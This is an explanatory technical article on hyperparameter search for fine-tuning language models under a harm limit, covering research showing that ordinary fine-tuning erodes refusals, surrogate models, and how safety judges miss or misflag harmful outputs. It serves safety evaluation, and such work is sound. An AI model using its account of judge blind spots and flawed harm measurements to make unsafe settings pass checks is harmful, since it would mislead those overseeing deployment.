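# Safe hyperparameter search when the harm metric is only partly observed

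## How the search works and where harm enters

A hyperparameter is a value that people fix before a system trains or runs, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. Examples include the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the batch size (how many training examples each update uses) and the threshold at which a filter blocks a reply. Engineers mostly pick these values for performance, but they also affect how often the system does harm. Anyone who wants to limit that harm has to search for good values while observing the harm only partly. The measurements are noisy, and the judge (the classifier, language model or person that labels an output as harmful or not) makes mistakes. Some harm shows up months later, and some is never measured.

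A setting x is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, with performance f(x) and true harm rate h(x). Before the search starts, the team fixes a harm limit L, the highest harm rate it will accept. The excess harm is g(x) = h(x) − L, and a setting is safe when g(x) ≤ 0. In a trial, the team trains or runs the system once at a setting and measures what it can. The trial is a violation if h(x) > L, whether or not the measurement shows it.

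In a hypothetical example similar to published problems, a team fine-tunes a finished chat model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data. The team has to choose a learning rate and a batch size. It measures performance with a quality score on ordinary questions. To measure harm, it sends each tuned model a fixed set of requests that the model should refuse, and a judge labels the answers. The harm metric is the share of answers labeled harmful, and its limit L is 5%.

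### Harm moves with the settings

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and that the amount of damage depends on the settings. They took Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it for one pass over about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harm rate is the share of answers with the top score. Before fine-tuning it was 0.3%, a single answer. Afterwards it was as follows:

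| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Smaller batches were mostly worse, though a batch size of 128 produced slightly more harmful answers than 64, by one in the upper row and nine in the lower. More training did not always increase harm. At the officially recommended values (learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 128), the rate was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. All eight cells of the grid, including the recommended one, exceed a 5% limit.

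The grid records harm but not performance, so it doesn't show how much quality, if any, is lost in the safer cells. The harm rate also depends on both the model and the harm metric. Qi and colleagues tested the model from the recommended cell on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and searched its answers for refusal phrases. This gave a harm rate of 5.2%, compared with 16.1% using the GPT-4 judge and the other prompts.

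In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, presented at the language-modelling conference COLM, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested whether better settings would have avoided most of the damage. They started from a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8 on each of two graphics processors, then varied the batch size, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the gradient accumulation steps (how many batches the training code adds up before it updates the weights). A model that has learned little will also have forgotten little, so they trained models with the gentler settings for more passes to rule out this explanation for low harm. They measured harm as the share of answers to the 520 prompts that contained no refusal phrase, and performance with MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that a language model grades on a ten-point scale.

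With the Llama model and Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 instructions, the best settings cut the harm rate from 15.96% to 4.62% while the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. Harmful answers fell from 83 to 24 out of 520, and three more would have put the result over a 5% limit. On Alpaca, the harm rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, still well over that limit, and the MT-Bench score slipped from 4.98 to 4.67. Tuning on Dolly also cut the harm rate for two other small models, from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. In all four pairings of a model with an ordinary dataset, good settings cut the harm rate by more than half, but only Llama with Dolly got below 5%. Even in that case, the tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned recipe on prompts that invite toxic text (6.37% against 5.66%), and its score on harmless prompts fell from 80.48 to 74.76.

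Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that capability gains from fine-tuning inevitably reduce safety, and they derive limits on this trade-off for two safety-aware fine-tuning methods. The Dolly result, where both numbers improved, is probably a weaker counterexample than it seems. A default recipe can be poor enough that a better one improves both safety and capability, and a real trade-off may appear only once no such improvements remain. The Alpaca result, where harm and quality fell together, fits that reading.

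For anyone running a search, the most useful finding in Kim and colleagues may come from a side experiment. They added random noise to the original model's weights and tracked both scores. At a certain noise level, refusals had disappeared while the MT-Bench score was declining only slowly. Performance therefore gives poor warning of harm, and a team that tunes on f alone can far exceed the harm limit without noticing.

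### Predicting settings that nobody has tried

The team has no formula for f or h. It can only choose a setting, train the model, and measure the two values, so the literature calls such functions black boxes. Each measurement also takes a lot of compute. One pass over Dolly took Kim and colleagues about 45 minutes on two graphics processors, for a model that is small by current standards, and they describe trial and error over pairs of hyperparameters as cost-inefficient. Trying every combination of 20 learning rates and six batch sizes would take 120 training runs.

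Bayesian optimisation is a way to search with fewer trials. After each trial, software fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software uses these predictions to pick the next trial. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) recommend it over other black-box methods when measurements are costly and noisy, and describe problems in which tens of experiments may be enough.

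The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Suppose the team has run n trials at settings x₁, …, xₙ and measured y₁, …, yₙ, where each measurement is the true value plus random noise of variance τ². Before any data, the Gaussian process assumes the same average m everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′) that states how strongly the values at two settings vary together. Let c(x) be the list of kernel values between a new setting x and each of the n tried ones, and K the n-by-n table of kernel values among the tried ones. The prediction at x is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

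μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

where I is the identity matrix and m is subtracted from every measurement. The first line starts from the average and shifts it towards what nearby trials found. The second starts from full uncertainty and takes some away for every trial close by. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the trials are and how noisy they are, and the measured values do not enter.

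For example, suppose the quality score has a prior mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the only trial so far scored 6. At a neighbouring setting whose correlation with the tried one is 0.8, the predicted mean is 5 + 0.8/1.25 = 5.64 and the standard deviation is 0.70. At a distant setting with correlation 0.1, the trial barely changes the prediction: the mean is 5.08 and the standard deviation is still practically 1.

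All of that rests on the kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²),

with one length scale ℓⱼ for each hyperparameter. A long length scale for batch size means that a trial at 32 tells the team a good deal about 128; a short one means that it must go and look. The Matérn kernels, the other standard family, allow rougher functions. Software normally estimates the length scales from the trials themselves, and Stenger and colleagues warn that with few trials the estimates can be poor; they advise a prior that keeps them within a sensible range. For harm the error matters most in one direction. If the length scale is too long, σ(x) comes out too small, and the surrogate gives confident predictions of low harm in places where nobody has measured any.

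A second Gaussian process, for g, models harm in the same way. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, fit independent models to the objective and to each constraint. A harm limit concerns the true rate, so the right variance for judging whether a setting is safe is σ²(x), which describes uncertainty about the true value. The variance of a new measurement is larger, σ²(x) + τ².

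### Choosing the next trial

The rule that scores untried settings and so decides the next trial is the acquisition function. The classic one is expected improvement. Let t be the best performance so far, and count how far a new setting would exceed t on average, with zero for every outcome that falls short. For a normal prediction this average has a closed form. Gelbart and colleagues give it for minimisation; turned round for maximising f, it reads

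EI(x) = σ(x) [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − t) / σ(x),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density. A setting scores well if its predicted mean is high or if its uncertainty is large, so the rule mixes refinement of good regions with visits to unknown ones.

In the one-trial case above, the surrogate estimates the tried setting at 5.8, slightly below the measured 6, to allow for noise, so we use t = 5.8. The surrogate predicts that both untried settings will fall below t, but the neighbour has an expected improvement of 0.21 and the distant setting 0.14, so the search tries the neighbour first. Measuring the neighbour reduces its uncertainty, and if the result is poor, the distant setting can have the higher expected improvement in the next round.

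The team first runs a few trials spread over the space. Stenger and colleagues suggest the number of hyperparameters plus four, which makes six for learning rate and batch size. The software fits the surrogate to the results and proposes the setting with the highest acquisition value. The team trains with that setting, measures the result and adds it to the record, and the software refits. This repeats until the budget runs out, when the team should choose the tried setting with the best predicted mean. The best single measurement is a worse guide because, when readings are noisy, the top one tends to be partly due to luck. Noise is also a problem for expected improvement, whose standard form treats measurements as exact. For noisy problems, Stenger and colleagues prefer rules based on information gain.

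Many teams will first meet a different method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It is the default in Optuna, a widely used library for hyperparameter search, according to Packt's *Implementing TPE*. According to Optuna's documentation, the method fits one probability density to the settings of the best trials so far and another to the settings of all remaining trials, then proposes the value at which the ratio of the first density to the second is largest. If the good runs cluster around a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the poor ones rarely fall there, the next trial will be near 10⁻⁵. A Gaussian process predicts the result at a given setting, whereas the Parzen estimator models the setting given that the result was good or poor. The density ratio serves as a stand-in for expected improvement, according to the notes to Docs.rs' *optimizer 1.0.0*, a separate library with a similar interface.

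The Parzen estimator easily handles integer and categorical hyperparameters, and it scales to more hyperparameters than a Gaussian process handles comfortably. One drawback for a search with a harm limit is that it fits each hyperparameter separately unless the user selects the multivariate version, but hyperparameters can interact. In the grid of Qi and colleagues, the effect of batch size, in percentage points, was about twice as large at the higher learning rate. A more serious drawback is that the estimator produces a ratio of densities, not a predicted harm rate with a standard deviation, so it does not directly give the probability that g(x) ≤ 0. Most of the methods for constraints and safety that Stenger and colleagues review build on Gaussian processes. In practice, a user who gives Optuna performance and harm as two separate objectives without naming a method also gets NSGA-II, an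 evolutionary algorithm, instead of the Parzen estimator.

### What to ask the search for

Because the team cares about both performance and harm, it has to define "best". It can minimise harm above a performance floor by finding the x with the lowest h(x) among settings where f(x) is at least F. This suits a product that is useless below a certain quality. As long as the floor is within reach, the search always returns a setting, but that setting may be unsafe. On Alpaca, the least harmful model that Kim and colleagues report from tuning these settings was at 8.08%, and a search with a floor would return it as the best.

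Alternatively, the team can maximise performance f(x) subject to the harm limit g(x) ≤ 0. If no setting meets the limit, the search correctly returns nothing. Because nobody knows g exactly, Gelbart and colleagues require only that the constraint hold with a chosen probability, Pr(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ (they use the opposite sign for g). Their example is a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters must like. A requirement that at most 5% of a chat model's answers be harmful has the same form. With a Gaussian process for g, the probability of meeting the limit is Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)). A setting with a predicted harm rate of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point is below the 5% limit with probability 84%. To reach 95% with the same standard deviation, the predicted rate would have to be about 3.4%. The 5% harm limit L and the 5% accepted chance δ of exceeding it are separate choices,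 and a report should state both.

The remaining option is to trace the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which consists of the settings that no other setting beats on one count without being worse on the other. Stenger and colleagues point out that this needs no threshold in advance, and people can pick a point from the curve afterwards. This helps an organisation that has not yet agreed on L. But it takes more trials, since many go to parts of the curve that nobody will use, and people are tempted to set the limit after seeing what they would gain from a higher one.

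A fourth approach is popular because any optimiser can run it: fold both numbers into a single score, f(x) − w·h(x), with some weight w. Suppose the candidates are these, with harm counted in percentage points:

| Setting | Performance | Harm rate | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2% | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| B | 5.3 | 5% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 6.2 | 8% | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At a weight of 0.1 the winner is C, which breaks the 5% limit. Its high performance outweighs the penalty for harm, and a log that holds only the score of 5.4 doesn't show the breach. At 0.3 the winner is A, which is safe but gives up quality. B is the right answer under the limit, but no weight selects it, because C comes first below 0.2 and A comes first above it. A large enough gain in performance can offset harm at any weight, but no gain makes up for crossing a limit.

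A related problem arises within training, where researchers commonly add a safety loss to the task loss with a fixed weight. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports failures of this fixed weighting and attributes them to task updates that conflict with safety updates. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting the rate of safety regressions directly, and reports fewer of them than with weighted baselines. Both papers study losses within one training run, whereas the score above is used to choose between runs, so they support the point about weights only by analogy.

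### A safe result, safe trials, or a truthful map

People use "safe search" to mean at least three different aims, and a method that achieves one can fail badly at the others.

The weakest safety requirement applies only to the setting that the team deploys, which must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0. Violations during the search are acceptable. Stenger and colleagues call this constrained Bayesian optimisation.

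Requiring safe trials throughout is much stricter. Every setting the team tries must keep harm below the limit, including the early ones, when the surrogate has almost no data. These methods need at least one setting that the team already knows to be safe. They search outwards from it through a safe set, the settings that the surrogate currently classes as below the limit with a stated confidence. In the fine-tuning example, the officially recommended recipe would be an unsafe starting point, at least as scored by the GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues. A learning rate close to zero would work, since it leaves the model almost unchanged. Because the search stays within the safe set, it may never reach a good region that lies on the far side of an unsafe one.

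Another aim is to map the whole space accurately, labelling each setting safe, unsafe or, where the evidence can't settle it, undetermined. A search for the best safe setting doesn't produce this map, because it concentrates its trials near that setting and covers the rest thinly. Nor does a search that never risks a violation, because it stays out of the doubtful regions and so cannot show which of them are unsafe. Gelbart and colleagues make a similar distinction between their own aim, finding a single best point, and that of an earlier method, which continues until it has classified every candidate. Someone who later wants to change the learning rate needs the map, because a certificate for one setting is of little help.

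### When a trial itself does harm

The right aim depends largely on what happens during a trial. In the fine-tuning example, the tuned model answers stored prompts on the team's own machines, the judge labels the answers, and no user reads them. A violation there uses some hours of computation, and the team learns from it which settings exceed the limit. Forbidding violations would protect nobody and would leave the surrogate with worse information.

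Other trials affect people or equipment. A company that tunes a content filter's threshold on live traffic exposes users to whatever a bad threshold lets through. A clinic that adjusts a device's dose on a patient risks giving that patient an overdose. In control engineering, Stenger and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value, and researchers have used safe search on flying quadrotors and legged robots, where one bad setting can wreck the hardware. In all these cases, the violation is itself the harm the limit was meant to prevent, and finding an excellent setting later does not undo it.

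Offline trials can still cause harm. If people do the judging, they have to read the harmful answers. If the model can send messages or run code while the team tests it, a trial may have effects outside the test. A project can also move from offline to live trials halfway through. The chat team may spend thirty trials on stored prompts, where a violation does little harm, and then compare its two best settings on a small share of real conversations. Every trial from then on involves users, and a search rule that was sensible for stored prompts now puts them at risk.

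## Measuring harm and recording what was not measured

After each trial, the chat team divides the number of answers its judge flagged by the number of answers to get a harm figure for the surrogate. This figure can be far from the true rate h(x). The optimiser receives only this number, so the team has to keep track of how it was obtained.

### Ways of seeing only part of the harm

The most common problem is testing with too few prompts. If a team scores n independent answers at a setting with true harm rate h, the measured rate has a standard error of √(h(1 − h)/n). At a true rate of 40%, that is 15.5 percentage points with 10 prompts and 6.9 with 50. At a true rate near a 5% limit, 50 prompts give a standard error of 3.1 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 475 prompts. Kim and colleagues' only result below 5%, for Llama tuned on Dolly, has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the true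 rate could easily be above the limit.

Test prompts are often related, which makes the real error larger than the formula suggests. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%. A harm test that counts twenty rewordings of one request as independent prompts has the same problem.

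The formula also leaves out the randomness of training. A team that trains only once per setting can't tell a bad setting from an unlucky run. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

Some trials return no value because training diverges, a graphics processor runs out of memory, or the judge's server times out. High learning rates, which raised harm in the grid of Qi and colleagues, also often make training diverge, so values may be missing exactly where harm is worst.

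Other harm appears late. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents, language models that carry out tasks, as they store more memory with use. A test on the first day cannot detect harm that depends on months of memory. A running count of harmful events is only a lower bound on the final count.

Untested harm types and languages are easy to overlook because they leave no gap in a results table. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into eight languages besides English, then tested the models on 440 requests they should refuse. Before tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the requests in English and 17.7% in Portuguese. After cautious tuning on Portuguese data, it complied with 36.8% in English and 42.5% in Portuguese. Testing only in English would have shown a rise of about 7 percentage points and missed the rise of about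 25 points in Portuguese.

The team can still put bounds on the overall harm rate when some conversations are untested. Suppose that 80% of a product's conversations are in English, with a harm rate of 3%, and nobody has tested the other languages. The overall rate then lies between 2.4% and 22.4%, since the untested 20% could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful. Ameur and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for cases where nobody has checked the judge on part of the data. In one of their examples, which measured task success, the bounds were 44.5% and 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short tasks gave 43.1%, which is outside the bounds.

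Even when every answer gets a label, the label can be wrong. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports a check in which people labeled 500 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 outputs that people considered safe and missed three that they considered unsafe.

Finally, some harm metrics are differences between two measurements. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, measure harm as the drop in a model's average refusal rate compared with the model before fine-tuning. This drop can't be calculated unless someone also ran the original model on the same prompts with the same judge. A published figure for the original model is a poor substitute, because Qi and colleagues got a very different harm rate for the same model with different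 prompts and a different judge.

### Missing by accident, or because of the harm

Why values are missing matters more than how many are missing. Statisticians call values missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data, such as the batch size, and missing not at random if that chance depends on the unseen value itself.

Suppose a tuned model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the team sends all of them to a commercial judge. If a network fault loses 50 answers regardless of their content, the team can expect about 95 harmful answers among the remaining 950, which is still 10%. If the judge's provider instead blocks half of the harmful answers for breaking its terms of use, only 50 of the 950 scored answers are harmful, or 5.3%. Both cases leave 950 scored answers, so the team can tell the sound estimate from the one that is about half the true rate only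 if it records why answers are missing.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. It also warned that the interrupted runs could bias the results.

If the team does not know why answers are missing, it can calculate the harm rate twice, counting the missing answers first as all harmless and then as all harmful. The true rate lies between the two results, whatever the reason. In the case of the blocked answers, the range is 5% to 10%. The range is wide when many answers are missing.

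Even when harm measurements are missing at random, the team loses information. If every run with a batch size of 128 fails for lack of memory, the failures don't bias the measurements at smaller batch sizes, but the team learns nothing about harm at 128. A surrogate can account for missing and bounded values through its likelihood, the part of the model that links true values to measurements, if the record marks which values are missing and which are bounded.

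### What to write down after each trial

The software that runs a search generally expects a number, so a hurried engineer may enter 0 for a run that crashed. From then on, the surrogate treats an unknown setting as perfectly safe and recommends its neighbours. To prevent this, the record needs a status that is separate from the value. It also needs more than one row per trial, since the same model can have a measured rate in English and none in Portuguese. A workable format has one row for every combination of trial and harm test:

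| Trial | Harm test | Status | Answers planned | Scored | Flagged | Reason for gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | English | Measured | 200 | 200 | 0 | none |
| 7 | Portuguese | Not tested | 200 | 0 | blank | No translated prompts |
| 7 | English, after 90 days of stored memory | Pending | 200 | 0 | blank | Due in January |
| 8 | English | Partly measured | 200 | 188 | 9 | Provider blocked 12 answers |
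| 9 | English | Failed | 200 | 0 | blank | Training diverged |

Only the first row contains a measured zero. The blank cells must stay blank in every file and script that handles them later.

Counts are more useful than percentages here. Zero flagged answers out of 200 rules out, at 95% confidence, a flagged rate above about 1.5%, while zero out of 10 rules out only rates above 26%. Both would appear as "0%". In trial 8, the judge flagged 4.8% of the answers it scored, just under the 5% limit. The flagged share of all 200 answers could be anywhere from 4.5% to 10.5%, depending on how many of the 12 blocked answers would have been flagged, so the trial has not shown that the setting meets the limit.

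Each row should also identify the complete setting, the random seed, the model and prompt versions, and the judge with its threshold. If people labelled some of the outputs, the row should include the number of labels and each output's probability of being selected for labelling. If the metric is a difference from a baseline, the row should also identify the baseline run.

It should also include a performance score, because a measured harm score of zero doesn't always mean that a model is safe. When Hawkins and colleagues trained some models for five passes over the data, compliance with harmful requests frequently fell to zero, which they took as a sign that the models had collapsed. A model that can't write a usable answer to anything will pass a harm test, and the collapse will show up only in its results on ordinary questions.

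*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes rules for using language models as judges in medicine. In the framework's higher-risk tiers, any untested critical safety dimension blocks deployment. A team can apply this rule to its own hyperparameter settings only if its records include a "not tested" status.

### Turning a flagged rate into a harm rate

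Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. A team estimates both by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing their labels with the judge's. The flagged rate then consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

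Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the outputs. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless outputs, which far outnumber the harmful ones.

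With this judge, a model that never does harm would still have a flagged rate of 5%, so holding the raw flagged rate to a 5% limit would reject almost everything. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the first equation to convert the limit instead of the measurement. A true rate of 5% corresponds to a flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. For this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

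The formula can return a negative rate, as it would here with a flagged rate of 4%, which gives −1.3%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge's specificity is higher on these outputs than on the ones people labelled. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero, which is reasonable for reporting, but the team should also record the uncut value because a negative rate may mean that the calibration doesn't fit.

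The corrected rate is less certain than the flagged rate, since the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² Sp(1 − Sp)/N₀ + h² Se(1 − Se)/N₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the flagged rate among n outputs, h the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample. With 500 judged outputs and 100 human labels of each kind, the 6.7% estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 13%. Most of that comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Labelling 400 harmless outputs instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, whereas extra harmful ones hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and then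 using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Recent checks against human labels show how large the correction can be. For *Remembering More, Risking More*, a human annotator reviewed 855 pairs of responses. Among the responses that agents gave without any stored memory, the judge flagged 114, 79 of them correctly, and missed four harmful ones. The judge's harm rate was therefore 13.3%, compared with the annotator's 9.7%. The judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged harmless responses even more often. Its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 86%, so a true harm rate of 5% would appear as a flagged rate of 18%.

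Both papers conclude that their reported harm rates are upper bounds. That is reasonable for each rate alone, but a search compares settings, and upper bounds on two rates do not show how much the rates differ. *SARSteer* also argues that its method's benefit is, if anything, larger than reported. This would follow if false alarms were equally common with and without the method. If the method removes false alarms as well as harm, the reported benefit is too large.

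### When the judge's errors change with the setting

If a judge misses more harm at one setting than at another, the search can select the more harmful setting. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms (its specificity is 1). At setting A, it catches 80% of harmful answers and flags 8% of all answers, so the true harm rate is 10%. At setting B, it catches only 40% and flags 6%, so the true rate is 15%, but a search that minimizes the flagged rate picks B.

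Correcting both settings with a single sensitivity does not help. If the team measured it once on a mixture of outputs and got 0.6, the corrected rates are 13.3% for A and 10% for B, which is still the wrong order. Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error of such a shared correction. For harm it is

[h(Se − Se₀) + (1 − h)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1),

where Se₀ and Sp₀ are the shared values, and Se and Sp the judge's actual ones at this setting. The error is +3.3 points for A and −5 points for B. The order of two settings flips when the gap between their errors, here 8.3 points, is larger than the gap between their true rates, here 5 points, and works in the opposite direction.

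In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues supplied the shared correction with error rates free of sampling noise. The correction was still off by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the right ranking in 250 repetitions. The benchmark measured task success rather than harm, but the algebra is the same. They also cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest task records to 0.18–0.48 on the longest. Settings such as a limit on answer length could plausibly change a harm judge's sensitivity in a similar way.

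*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs. The judges' accuracy depended on both the model that produced the output and the category of harm. For example, on requests without any manipulation, the same judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Half the outputs in that sample were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

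These figures overstate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. In the study, people labeled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy cases where a model plainly refuses. It also meant that nobody looked at harmful outputs the first judge had missed. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy varies between models, but weak evidence about the overall error rate.

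Asking a judge several times and taking the majority can make the comparison between settings worse. If each of three independent calls catches a harmful answer with probability 0.8, the majority catches it about 90% of the time, but if each catches it with probability 0.4, the majority does so only 35% of the time. Setting A's flagged rate would rise to 9% and setting B's would fall to 5.3%, so B, the wrong choice, would look safer by a wider margin.

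A panel of different judges seems more promising. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges are, in principle, enough to recover the true rate without human labels if their errors are independent for a given output. In practice, judges tend to share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges almost all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with people.

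### Combining judge labels with human labels

The more dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of each setting's own outputs. Labeling enough outputs to rely on human labels alone is expensive, but *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many machine predictions and needs no assumption about how accurate those predictions are.

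Suppose the judge flags 4% of 1,000 outputs that have no human labels. On another 100 outputs from the same setting, the judge flags 3 and people flag 6, so the judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low on the labeled outputs. Adding that difference to the judge's 4% gives an estimate of 7%. A search that used only the judge's figure would have put this setting below the 5% limit.

A more general version, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), has a weight λ on the judge's labels:

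estimate = λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs) + (human rate on labelled outputs) − λ × (judge's rate on labelled outputs)

The calculation above uses λ = 1. With λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge and is just the 6% from the human labels. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, even if the judge is badly biased, so the choice of λ affects only the precision.

How much the judge helps depends on whether it flags the same outputs as people do. If its three flags are all among the six outputs that people flagged, the 7% estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the human labels alone. The standard error rises to 3.0 points if all three flags are on other outputs, and the team would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. A suitable λ protects against this. Even when all three flags match, the 95% interval runs from about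 3.4% to 10.6%, so 100 human labels are too few to tell whether this setting meets a 5% limit.

The method depends on both groups of outputs being random draws from the same setting. Lee and colleagues warn that it can become biased if the two groups come from different sources, whereas their own correction stays unbiased. Ameur and colleagues show that Lee's correction fails when error rates differ between systems. These results are compatible because they concern different changes. Lee's correction works when only the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled sample and the test, since the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but it fails when the outputs are of a different kind, which changes those rates too. A hyperparameter search can cause both sorts of change, so using labels from trial 1 to correct trial 20 is risky.

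Within a setting, the team can focus human review where it is most useful, as long as it sets each output's chance of selection in advance and records it. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 outputs. People check all 40 and find 30 harmful. They also check a random 5% of the other 960, which is 48 outputs, and find 2 harmful. Each of those two represents 20 outputs, so the estimated total is 30 + 40 = 70 harmful outputs, or 7%, from 88 human labels. The missing labels don't bias this estimate because the team chose at random which unflagged outputs to check. If the team had checked only the flagged outputs, it would have found 30 harmful ones and missed more than half of the estimated total.

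Ameur and colleagues use a refined form of this weighting, which kept the largest bias below 0.3 points in their four-agent benchmark. In another simulation, they compared it with estimating the judge's error rates separately for each of 48 kinds of task record. With 600 human labels, only 21% of new records were of a kind with enough labels for a separate estimate, and with 4,800 labels, 80% were. The average error of this second method fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points as labels were added, while human checks on a random 12% of records gave an average error of about 2 points throughout.

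The chat team would need 3,000 human labels to label 100 outputs at each of 30 settings. It can save effort by labelling few outputs at settings that are clearly far above the limit and many at settings close to it, but it still has to choose the outputs within each setting at random.

### A search that scored its own filter

A small study, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, December 2025), shows several of these problems in one search. Abdulkadir tuned the safeguards around Mistral-7B-Instruct without changing the model's weights. Each of the 48 configurations turned each of four blocks of safety instructions on or off and used one of three filter modes. The filter used a classifier to estimate the probability that an exchange was harmful, and replaced the model's answer with a canned refusal if that probability was above a threshold.

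Abdulkadir first tested all 48 configurations on 50 prompts from each of three datasets: requests for malware, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) and harmless requests. He then ran 24 trials with Optuna on 10 prompts per dataset and re-scored the five best configurations on the full 50. The search minimised a weighted sum, with 40% on each of the two attack rates, 10% on flagged answers to harmless requests and 10% on response time. He reports that Optuna found configurations about as good as the best in the full grid, using about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the running time.

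The tenfold saving doesn't count re-scoring the finalists. The full grid took 48 × 150 = 7,200 responses. The Optuna trials took 24 × 30 = 720 and the finalists another 5 × 150 = 750, for a total of 1,470, so the saving in responses is about fivefold. Most of it comes from using a fifth as many prompts per trial, and the rest from running half as many trials.

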